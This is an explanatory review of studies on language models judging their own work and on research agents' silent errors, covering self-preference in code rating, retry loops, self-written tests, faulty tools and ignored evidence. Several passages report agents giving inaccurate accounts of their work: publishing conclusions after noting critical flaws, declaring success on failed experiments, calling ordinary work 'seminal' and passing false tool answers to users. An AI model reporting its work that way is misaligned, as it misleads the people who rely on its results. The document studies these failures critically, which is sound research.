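Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on short Python problems. They first showed a model one solution and asked whether the model had written it. The answers were close to useless (J between about 0 and 0.16). GPT-5 never claimed authorship in 1,668 tries.

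The models seemed to do better when they had to pick their own solution from a pair, but they may have been picking the longer one. GPT-5 picked its own over Grok 4 Fast's 82 percent of the time, while a rule that always picked the longer solution scored 97.5 percent on the same pairs. Claude Haiku picked its own solutions over GPT-5's, which were usually longer, only 31.5 percent of the time. Across 14 pairings, the success rate had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution was the longer one.

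Barkhordar and Thapa then asked the models which solution was better, without saying who wrote each one. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75 percent of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude Haiku's in 63 and 64 percent of the same pairs, so Claude Haiku favored its own work by about 11 points more than the other judges did. Much of this came from a preference for documented code, which Claude Haiku writes a lot of. It also tended to choose the documented solution when it compared two other models' work.

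The researchers then removed comments and explanatory text and gave variables generic names, which didn't change how many programs passed their tests. After these changes, Claude Haiku chose its own solution in 48 percent of pairs, and Gemini chose Claude's in 49 percent. None of the other pairings had shown a clear self-preference before the changes. The programs averaged at most 20 lines and most of the judges were small or fast models, so larger models might recognise longer code better.

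These studies are consistent with the findings of Khullar and colleagues. The judges in these studies were shown each program in a fresh conversation, and Khullar's rater also judged its own patches well under that condition.

### Four possible explanations

One explanation is that a model treats text in its own turn as settled and text in a user's message as something to respond to. Tsui's planted errors support this, since the words are identical and only their position and label change. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *The Self-Correction Illusion* while also asking the model to check. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning. In some conditions they then repeated the claim in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block of stored memory.

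GPT-4o explicitly rejected the wrong claim 40 percent of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and 90 percent of the time when a user's message repeated it. Moving the claim out of the reasoning raised the rejection rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 points under the best placement, though each combination had only 30 problems. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right value anyway without mentioning the wrong one.

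Repeating the claim changed its position but also made it stand out more. When Chen and colleagues set the copy apart with brackets or tags but gave it no new role, this alone produced part of the gain for the model they tested. Position also can't explain the patch results, because the rater scored another model's code accurately when it appeared in the rater's own turn. However much position contributes, a fresh session removes its effect because the work is then presented as outside material.

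Familiarity of style is a second possible cause, but by itself it seems to matter little when a model rates whether code is correct. Some researchers have argued that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own text is the most predictable of all. However, a patch is just as familiar in a fresh conversation, where the AUROC was 0.99. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* likewise found no significant preference for a judge's own selections after correcting for their quality and for each judge's severity. A fresh session would not remove whatever effect familiarity has, because the text stays the same. Removing comments and names only partly hides the author. A simple program that Barkhordar and Thapa trained for the purpose could still tell most of the cleaned-up solutions apart.

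Khullar and colleagues favour the third explanation, commitment to an earlier choice. People also tend to defend decisions they have made. In a multiple-choice test, models rated every option, chose one, then rated them all again. The chosen option's rating rose, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with code.

Commitment would explain why the bias is strongest on-policy, but it is hard to say what commitment is in a language model. In the previous-turn condition, the researchers pasted a patch the model had written earlier into a new conversation without the reasoning behind it, so the model had no memory of choosing it. The model's own patch and another model's patch differed only in wording and content, yet it was lenient only towards its own. Something in the patch must therefore have caused the leniency, but only when the patch appeared in a previous turn. The model may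 pick up traces of its own style that it can't identify when asked. Or the patch may follow an approach the model would choose again, so it looks right once the conversation treats it as decided. The published results don't show which explanation is correct. In either case, a fresh session should remove the effect if it leaves out the earlier conversation and the model's arguments for its solution.

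The last explanation is that the model still lacks the knowledge it needed to avoid the error, so it would miss the same error in anyone's work. This fits the small models that missed between 89 and 96 percent of their own errors when those errors appeared in a user's message, and GPT-4-turbo's poor verdicts on code regardless of who wrote it. It doesn't fit the drop in AUROC from 0.99, because the rater recognised its failing patches in a fresh conversation. How much missing knowledge matters probably depends on the model and the task.

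A fresh session doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. In the mirroring experiment, a fresh session might help an agent notice the misreported average, but a model that did not see why the comparison was unfair would most likely accept the comparison again.

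## What happens when faulty code runs without crashing?

An agent that writes code gets external feedback whenever it runs a program. If the program crashes, the error message is the same no matter who wrote the code. Research agents use this feedback in a crash-and-retry loop:

1. The model writes or edits the program.
2. The harness runs it.
3. If the program crashes or takes too long, the harness sends the error message back to the model.
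4. The model edits the code, and the harness runs it again.
5. The loop ends when the program finishes or the model runs out of attempts.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system with such a loop, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. After a crash or a timeout, the model had up to four more attempts. Once a program finished, the harness gave the model the results and prompted it to take notes as if in a lab journal and plan the next experiment, for up to five rounds. In one set of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed the experiments for 38 of the 49 ideas that had passed a novelty check, and GPT-4o did so for 17 of 41.

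The loop builds on earlier work in which models debugged their own programs. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), a model looked at what its program returned, explained the code in plain words and then revised it. This raised accuracy by up to 12 percent on two benchmarks with tests, and by 2 to 3 percent on Spider, a set of database queries without such tests. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

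In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) found that self-repair often brought only modest gains for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and sometimes none, after accounting for the computation used by the extra attempts. The gains grew when a stronger model wrote the feedback, so Olausson and colleagues suspected that self-repair was limited by the models' ability to diagnose the fault. Tyen and colleagues came to a similar view about reasoning puzzles in the same year.

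### Why "it runs" becomes the stopping rule

A harness can detect whether a program has finished without any information about the experiment, but it has no correct answer to check the result against. So a program that finishes moves on to the next stage whether or not it carries out the experiment as planned.

A retry can turn a crash into a silent error. Suppose a program stops because it has loaded 5,000 pictures but only 4,999 labels. The model drops the last picture, and the program runs. But if the missing label was the first one, every remaining picture now has the next picture's label, and there is no longer a crash to show that something is wrong.

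Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the AI Scientist with GPT-4o on 12 ideas for recommender systems that use less energy. Five experiments never ran, often because the model kept cycling between faulty versions of the same code. One that did run tested whether cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and tests a model on each in turn, could save energy by using fewer parts. The program should have tried two, three, four and five parts, but it used two every time. It also never reran the ordinary method for comparison, and the new method appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because using fewer parts can save energy but can't improve performance.

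Neither fault produced an error message, and that program's length stayed exactly the same through the four later rounds of editing. In four of the seven experiments that ran, the code grew by at most four characters after the first round. The system wrote papers about all seven. The trial was small, with one dataset and one code template, but it shows how the loop handles a program that runs to completion.

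Lu and colleagues found a silent error in a paper they had picked out as a good example. The AI Scientist had designed a network with two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail. The detail branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. One line of code expanded the input from two numbers to four, but a later line used only the first two, so the branch never received the enlarged input. The network still beat the baseline on some datasets, but the paper's explanation of why the method worked was wrong. The paper's main results matched the logs exactly, so a comparison of the paper with the agent's files, like the one Alfaqeeh and colleagues made, would have shown that those results were properly supported.

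Newer systems do more to repair failed experiments. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SAGE, which considers several possible causes when an experiment fails. On 12 research topics, a blind reviewer (Claude Opus 4.8) gave SAGE an average of 52.0, compared with 48.2 for the second version of the AI Scientist and 24.8 for a simpler reflection method. The paper says that SAGE more often repairs experiments into "runnable, metrics-bearing artifacts". A topic without a paper counted as zero, so a system could raise its average just by getting more programs to run. Analysis of results remained weak, and SAGE and the AI Scientist were too close to separate on it. SAGE checks the numbers in its tables, but not whether the code carried out the method its paper describes.

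### Tests that an agent writes for itself

An agent can also write its own tests, but they may be based on the same misunderstanding as its code. In a variant of the mirroring experiment, the pictures show ten kinds of traffic sign, with 100 test pictures of each kind. Without mirroring, the classifier gets 92 of each kind right, an error rate of 8 percent.

Two of the signs are "turn left" and "turn right". The mirror image of a left arrow is a right arrow, but the program gives every mirrored copy the label of its original. Half of the left arrows in the training set now have the label "turn right", and half of the right arrows have the label "turn left". The classifier can only guess between the two and gets about 50 of each right. On the other eight kinds, mirroring helps, and it gets 95 right. In total it is right on

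(8 × 95 + 2 × 50) / 1,000 = 86 percent

of the test pictures, so the error rate is 14 percent. The agent reports that mirroring raises the error rate from 8 to 14 percent. If the program had swapped the two labels, and the classifier had then got 95 of every kind right, the rate would have fallen to 5 percent.

An agent might well write the first six of these tests:

| Test | Result on the faulty program |
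|---|---|
| The program finishes and writes an error rate between 0 and 100 percent | Passes |
| The training set has twice as many pictures as before | Passes |
| Every picture has one of the ten labels | Passes |
| Mirroring a picture twice gives back the original | Passes |
| The classifier's error on the training set falls during training | Passes |
| Every mirrored copy has the same label as its original | Passes |
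| A mirrored "turn left" sign has the label "turn right" | Fails |

A correct program would fail the sixth test, so an agent that trusted the test would try to fix code that was already correct. Only someone who had already thought of the problem would write the seventh test. Calculating the error rate separately for each kind of sign would also expose the fault, because the rate would be about 50 percent for two of the ten kinds.

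In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests help in ordinary software work. They gave ten coding agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 tasks from open-source projects. Each task has 2 to 10 stages, all in one session, in which the agent builds a feature and then extends it. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent never sees the results. It gets only the next request and continues from its own code. The agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages, but only 28.5 percent of the completed features worked.

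The agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8 percent of stages. Of these stages, 52.7 percent also passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4 percent of all stages that did. If a failing self-written test counts as a flag, the published percentages give a detection rate of about 18 percent and a false alarm rate of about 14 percent, so J, the difference between them, is about 0.04. These figures somewhat understate the tests' value because they leave out errors that a test revealed early in a stage and the agent then repaired. But a passing self-written test gave almost no information about whether the work was finished.

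The agents also usually dismissed failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. The agent ran the same test on its starting code to check this in only 23 of those 321 stages. Sometimes the agents were right to ignore the failure, since 45.2 percent of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests.

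Thorough tests also missed errors. In 239 stages that did not directly follow a failed stage, the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. In more than half of these, the agent had got the logic wrong or misread the requirement. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 such stages and found that in 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated what the hidden tests expected. In those 34, the agents had the information but tested for something else, as in the sixth test for the traffic signs.

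### Building on an earlier mistake

The agents rarely noticed their earlier errors. Three language models read the logs and judged that the agent had not noticed its earlier failure in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed stage. A human check of 60 of these stages agreed with the models on 56. The rate for individual agents ranged from 90.2 percent, for Hunyuan 4 Preview, to 99.0 percent. Hunyuan 4 Preview was also one of the three judges and comes from Tencent, the company behind the study, but the other agents' rates are so close that this hardly matters.

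Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. As with the reasoning puzzles, finding the mistake was harder than fixing it. Nobody had asked the agents to look for old errors, so the 94.9 percent reflects what they overlook without being prompted. A research agent that builds a second experiment on the code from the first is in the same position.

Testing hardly changed after a failure. For Claude Opus 5.5, tests made up 15.0 percent of actions after a failed stage and 15.3 percent after a passed one. This would be expected if the agent did not know that anything had gone wrong.

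The unnoticed errors hurt the agents' later work. Agents met the next request 70.2 percent of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6 percent of the time after failing one. Hard tasks cause failures in both stages, which could explain some of this gap. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents at the same stage of the same task, the rates were still 72.6 and 29.0 percent.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

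An agent that can't trust its tests can start over and see whether it gets the same answer. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each attempt 50 bug reports five times. The reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, and 44 percent of the patches worked. On 19 of the 50 problems, it submitted five patches and all five failed. If each run had the same independent 56 percent chance of failure, five failures in a row would have a probability of

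0.56⁵ ≈ 0.055

which comes to about 3 problems out of 50. The failures instead gathered on particular problems. The same thing happened on 33 problems for Llama, 7 for Claude and 4 for Gemini, which often stopped without submitting anything. None of the four models solved eight of the problems in any run, so for some of those the benchmark's own tests may be at fault.

Mehta overstates the similarity of the wrong patches for one problem by calling them "nearly identical". Their average overlap in text was between 0.18 and 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated problems. Two attempts at the same bug will share some text because they tend to edit the same part of the program, so it is more useful to compare the wrong patches with the model's patches in general. GPT-5's consistently wrong patches had an overlap of 0.27, and its patches across all 50 problems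 had 0.29, apparently on the same measure. The wrong patches therefore resembled one another about as much as any others did, and a similar patch from a second run is little evidence of whether either is correct.

Voting among several answers worked well for the maths problems that Huang and colleagues used, because when a model usually gets a problem right, the correct answer tends to win the vote. Voting can't help when all five answers are wrong. Repeating the training with different seeds has the same limit. In the traffic sign experiment, three seeds might give reassuringly similar error rates of 13.8, 14.0 and 14.1 percent because all three runs use the same wrong labels.

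Mehta also had GPT-5 write and run a failing test before changing any code. The success rate was 44.4 percent without this step and 44.0 percent with it, though the number of problems with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. If a model misreads the bug report and bases its test on that misreading, a patch with the same mistake will pass the test.

The models also changed code that needed no change. When Mehta applied the correct fix beforehand and gave the models the old bug report, they still edited the code in 60 to 90 percent of runs.

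### Wrong values without an error message

The error may also be in a tool the agent uses. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) built faults into simulated tools for tasks such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. He tested two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, one with extended reasoning and one without, on 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. In each faulty trial, one tool failed once. Three of the four types of fault produced an error message. The fourth returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one item.

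| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended as in a run without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Tool timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool was missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Input had a new name | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Tool returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

The agents reported a problem in 26.8 percent of the trials in which the tool had worked properly. J, the detection rate minus this false alarm rate, is about 0.65 for the three faults that gave an error message and 0.32 for the fault that gave a wrong value. A language model judged from each agent's text whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and its judgments matched a human's in 86 percent of a sample.

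Kraishan counted a task as recovered if the simulated files, bookings and accounts ended up as they did in another run without a fault, though even two runs without faults agreed only 63.3 percent of the time. A wrong value that the agent only reads and passes on to the user doesn't change any of these. This is why wrong values look almost harmless in the last column, even though the value an agent reads in an experiment is often the result.

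Neither extended reasoning nor an instruction to check results helped. The versions with extended reasoning treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than those without it, although the difference was clear only for Qwen3. They changed their plans more often but recovered no more often. Kraishan also told the two Claude versions to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 59.6 percent of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6 percent without it.

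### An error at step 2 that shows at step 23

Some silent errors eventually produce an error message, but too late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to enter the project's folder failed without printing anything. The model carried on as if the command had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. At step 23, it tried to record its work with git, a version-tracking program, and got an error saying the folder was not a repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

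This run is an extreme case of a common pattern. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Two people, starting from a language model's draft, marked three points in each run. The median positions were step 7 for the error that decided the outcome, around step 12 for the point after which the agent never got back on track, and around step 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. In nearly 58 percent of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the error but ignored or misread it. The most common single cause was an unchecked assumption, like the one about the folder.

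Successful runs also contained errors, and 71 percent of them recovered from at least one. Visible signs of trouble were about as frequent in successful runs (74 percent) as in failed ones (72 percent). Successful runs responded to at least one sign in 92 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for failed runs. Part of this difference arises because, for failed runs, the study counted only responses before the point of no return. In half of these runs, that point came no more than one step after the decisive error.

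These errors are also hard to see from outside the run. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each could still be recovered. It detected 18.2 percent of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8 percent when also given the main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the detection rate rose from 3 to 22 percent, because a reader can notice such an error only by comparing the run with the task's requirements.

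### From software to experiments

The agents in *FEATUREARC* and in the studies by Mehta, Kraishan and Zhao did general software and office work, not research. The mechanism should carry over to experiments, because experiment code also loads files, calls tools and builds on earlier code, and can finish with a wrong result in the same ways. The percentages carry over less well. About 140 of the 1,304 failed stages in *FEATUREARC* failed because the agent used different names or data types from those the hidden tests required. Such a mismatch would often do no harm in an experiment that uses only one agent's code. But silent errors are probably harder to notice in experiments, because a software task comes with a description of what the program should do, while an experiment has no such description of its result.

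Research also goes wrong in ways that have little to do with code. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the questions from 30 published studies of language models but withheld the methods and findings. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, mostly in August 2025. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right and how many of the original findings it recovered. Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to help trace each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error arose. Most errors came from planning the experiment and drawing conclusions, and fewer from writing or running the code. Coding errors may be undercounted, since a silent one is easy to miss in a log thousands of lines long. In a smaller set of tasks that needed heavier computation, a larger share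 of errors came from writing and running the code.

One of the 30 studies tested whether a language model's medical predictions depend on a patient's race. The original researchers removed every hint of race from the clinical notes, added back a single label, and compared the predictions for different labels. The agents added the labels to notes that still contained other hints, so their comparison could not isolate the effect of the label. Two of the four agents scored zero on this task in all three of their runs. Ordinary tests of the code would not have revealed the fault, because the code followed the plan.

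## Do research agents question results that look too good or too bad?

When the code works but the comparison is flawed, as with the race labels, the result is the only clue left. A score far outside the usual range suggests an earlier error, but only someone who knows that range and looks for the cause can find it.

### What questioning a result requires

To question the suspect error rate of 0.9 percent in the mirroring experiment, the agent first needs an expected range. The three earlier runs with mirrored pictures provide one. Their error rates averaged 7.7 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.26 points. Published results on the same data could provide another. Sometimes the data also set a hard limit on accuracy. If 5 percent of the test pictures have random wrong labels, even a perfect classifier will show an error rate of about 5 percent, and if the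 data contain no signal, it can only guess.

The agent then has to compare the new figure with that range. Here, 0.9 is about 26 standard deviations below the average. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but 0.9 would be unusual under any reasonable estimate.

Finally, the agent needs a follow-up test that could overturn the result. It could delete any copies of test pictures from the training set and retrain. If the error rate returns to about 8 percent, the leak produced the result. Rerunning the program with a new seed would not be enough, because any copies would still be in the training set. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents should focus on tests that try to refute a hypothesis. Its simple experiment shows how easily one dataset can produce conflicting but plausible hypotheses, so fitting the data is only weak evidence for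 an explanation.

Agents can miss even glaring anomalies. *Agon* (2026), a description of an autonomous research system by its builders, mentions a robot-control program that never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts. The system recorded every attempt as a normal completion. In other robotics experiments, the agent accepted videos of grippers closing on empty air as valid evidence. The builders attribute these failures to the system's lack of an internal model of what to expect. That may go too far, since language models can usually answer correctly when asked whether a gripper should touch the object. The system may have had the right expectation but never compared it with the video.

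A harness can make checking for unexpected results a separate step. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an automated laboratory for battery materials in which one agent's only job is to look for abnormal samples. It flags any sample whose conductivity is far from that of chemically similar samples. A second call to the model then proposes a cause, which researchers can test with another experiment.

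### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents treat their evidence, with more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. In some tasks the agent had to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation or a scan with an atomic force microscope. In others it had to infer something hidden. For example, it had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample and watching for colours and precipitates. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

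To examine the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and link the steps that depended on each other. They then searched the resulting diagrams for fixed patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers a result and goes on without using it | 68% |
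| The agent states a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

On 25 traces, the model's labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7 percent of the time, so the labelling seems sound. It is less clear how much harm the patterns do. Agents ignored evidence in 82 percent of traces on the procedural tasks and 60 percent on the tasks with hidden answers, yet they did much better on the procedural ones. Many tool outputs in a routine procedure need no response, and an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The 68 percent is therefore not an error rate. The figures for the hidden-answer tasks, where 63 percent of traces contained an untested hypothesis, are more worrying because an agent can succeed there only by using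 what it finds.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix this. In their statistical analysis, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the choice of harness accounted for 1.5 percent. But they compared only two harnesses, which differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. Neither harness forced the agent to respond to a contradictory result before continuing, so the 1.5 percent figure is weak evidence about how much such a requirement would help.

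Agents also received part of the record of an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate. On the tasks about unknown molecules and ions, agents improved only when they had nearly the whole solution.

### Agents that name a flaw and publish anyway

An agent that notices a problem may still do nothing about it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* presents AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs in which eight combinations of harness and model each attempted 100 tasks from published science in seven fields. The average run took 92 steps. Experts read a sample of runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. A judging agent with access to the code, logs and data then searched all 800 runs for these patterns and found 12,712 cases, about 16 per run.

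In 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5 percent, the agent wrote down a critical flaw when reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In one run, an agent comparing ways to forecast the energy needed for a building's heating and cooling reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4 percent. But the network had an R² of 0.076, meaning it explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that such networks typically exceed 0.6. In its review, the agent wrote that the comparison rested on a baseline that was "almost certainly broken" and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent figure. Retraining the network or reporting a simpler baseline would have taken one line of code.

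In this case, the result that looked too bad was the baseline's, which made the agent's own method look good. A low baseline score deserves as much suspicion as a high score for the new method.

The 82.5 percent probably overstates how often agents discover fatal flaws. The harness told them to criticise their own reports, so nearly every run would contain some criticism, and a model can write one without having found anything that would change a scientist's mind. The judging agent had to decide which criticisms were critical, and human experts found it harder to agree on failures of this kind than on others, such as a mismatch between code and report. Across all patterns, about 85 percent of the judge's findings matched those of the experts in a sample of 50 runs, but the study gives no separate figure for this pattern.

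Still, the heating case shows that the same document can contain both a claim and a correct diagnosis that refutes it. According to the study, this happens because a self-review is only more text, and nothing in the system makes the report depend on it. A harness could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, though the study didn't test this.

Agents also gave up on bad results too easily. In another run, the score was the average over six problems, one of which scored −12.1 while four others scored above zero. The agent correctly identified the worst problem as the most important. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent blamed a lack of data and used the rest of its budget on a problem it had already won. That raised the average by 0.07, the same gain it would have got from raising the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7.

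Agents also notice errors without acting on them outside research. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models used a web search, a code-running tool and a helper model, and the experimenters replaced some of the answers with plausible false ones. On average, the agents adopted 68.0 percent of the false search results and more than a third of the false answers from each of the other two tools. Some questioned a false answer in their reasoning, and stated the correct one, but then passed the false answer to the user. They rarely warned the user of the conflict.

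### When prior knowledge overrides the data

The agents in the tool study gave up correct beliefs too readily, but in data analysis agents can hold on to what they already believe. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the gene in question. In another they reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different option, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

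Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5, answered 95 percent of the original questions correctly, and 83 percent when given no data. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed the new data in 61 percent of runs and kept the old answer in 30 percent. When the evidence was missing, the agents said so in 35 percent of runs, but still gave the original answer in 84 percent of those. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was not in the dataset, then chose PECAM1 as the only option left.

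Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes to test whether prior knowledge was the cause. The evidence stayed the same, but an agent could no longer recall what a given gene usually does.

| Ten gene tasks, Claude agents | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without data | 87% | 27% |
| Runs that follow reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
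| Correct, reacts to missing evidence and follows reversed evidence | 39% | 69% |

When the gene names were replaced with codes, accuracy on the original data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis without recognising the genes. Apparently they could also read the reversed data when they saw the real names, but they often didn't base their answers on it. Coding the names also removes other hints in them, so Zhang and Li treat competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation, though not necessarily the only one. The strongest models were not the most responsive to reversed evidence. Across all 18 questions, Haiku 4.5 followed it in 72 percent of runs, Opus 5.5 in 59 percent and Sonnet 5 in 52 percent.

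A scientist might also keep the old answer. Suppose the textbook answer is 50 times as likely as its rival before anyone opens the file, and the data favour the rival by a factor of 10. The odds are then

50 × 1/10 = 5

to 1, still in favour of the textbook. It would be sensible to suspect a mislabelled file before rewriting the textbook. But a scientist who did this would report the conflict and check the file, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Reversals that contradicted no well-known biology, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, fared only slightly better, with 67 percent of runs following them.

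The output form included a question about whether the data supported the agent's answer. Agents claimed full support in only 13 percent of the runs that kept the old answer, compared with 84 percent of those that followed the reversed data. A harness could use that reply to flag results for another check.

Beliefs that agents acquire during a task can have the same effect as beliefs from training. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judging agents a false note, supposedly from an authority, about the work they were to assess. The agents had tools to check the work and collected decisive evidence, but they still reversed up to 40 percent of the verdicts they had got right without the note. Some checked, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for it, or stopped checking at the first sign that seemed to confirm it.

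### A good result with the wrong explanation

An agent can also get a correct result but explain it wrongly. The error causes problems later, when someone relies on the explanation under new conditions. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

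Three of the five agents that got no further guidance used a measure close to this one. They counted the photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's duration, so the length of their window varied between events. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial flash. None of the three tried a fixed window, which would have overturned their explanation. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the shares in their own simulated events are 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. Even the agents' own measure gave 0.51 for both particles at 25 metres.

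Another group of five agents received a background text falsely claiming that electrons have the higher early share. All five tested and rejected the claim. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and justified it by saying the muon's path alone should produce a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 at 10 metres. That agent checked a claim in its instructions more strictly than its own, much as the models in Khullar's experiments were more lenient towards their own patches, but a single run can't establish a tendency.

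Eulig found a correct-looking result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. Seven of the 28 runs offered no explanation for their final measure, so the rate among those that did was 7 in 21. The samples are small, and they include five control runs in which the agents were given the right measure and none had this problem.

Two checks together caught all seven cases. The first tests whether a general claim still holds under neighbouring conditions, such as a greater distance. It needs only the agent's claim, so a harness could apply it to new research. The second recomputes the result with a measure already known to be right, which a researcher exploring a new question wouldn't have.

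### Celebrating artefacts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at the research group Lossfunk to produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, and Claude Code ran them and wrote the papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

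The agents repeatedly declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. In one case, they tested a hypothesis even though the baseline scored 95 percent below established results, which made any comparison meaningless. Even in the successful project, no agent flagged degenerate output before a person stepped in. In its writing, Claude Code called ordinary work the first of its kind or a "seminal" contribution.

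Trehan and Chopra attributed part of this to the evaluating agent relying on summary files that the coding agent had written during the experiment, without going back to the raw logs. If an evaluator reads only that training finished and accuracy improved, it has no unusual number to question. They also suspect that training models to please people encourages optimistic readings of results, but they didn't test this. Their study covers four projects and gives no count of how often each failure occurred, so it can't provide a rate.

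Other practitioners have complained of the same habit. *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of several months of experiments with agents, uses the phrase "p-hacking and eureka-ing", which Trehan and Chopra adopt. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant, and eureka-ing means announcing a discovery too soon. A 2025 collection of experiments with GPT-5 by Bubeck and colleagues, which Trehan and Chopra also quote, describes models that declared success when their results were still obviously noise. In *Outrunning Your Headlights*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a user of Claude describes it as wanting to write a paper about a technique that lowers training loss by 0.001. The user adds that Claude usually notices the problem if it calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large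 by chance alone. The calculation supplies the expected range that was missing.

### Checking only the disappointing runs

An agent that investigates its results can still mislead if it chooses which ones to investigate based on whether it likes them. Suppose an agent tries 100 ideas for improving a classifier, and none has any real effect. Eighty runs have no bugs and show no change. The other 20 have bugs, which raise the score by 2 points in ten runs and lower it by 2 points in the other ten. For simplicity, the runs have no random variation.

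| What the agent investigates | Bugs left that raise the score | Bugs left that lower it | Average gain over 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Disappointing runs, finding every bug | 10 | 0 | +0.2 points |
| All runs, finding half of each kind of bug | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Promising runs, finding every bug | 0 | 10 | −0.2 points |

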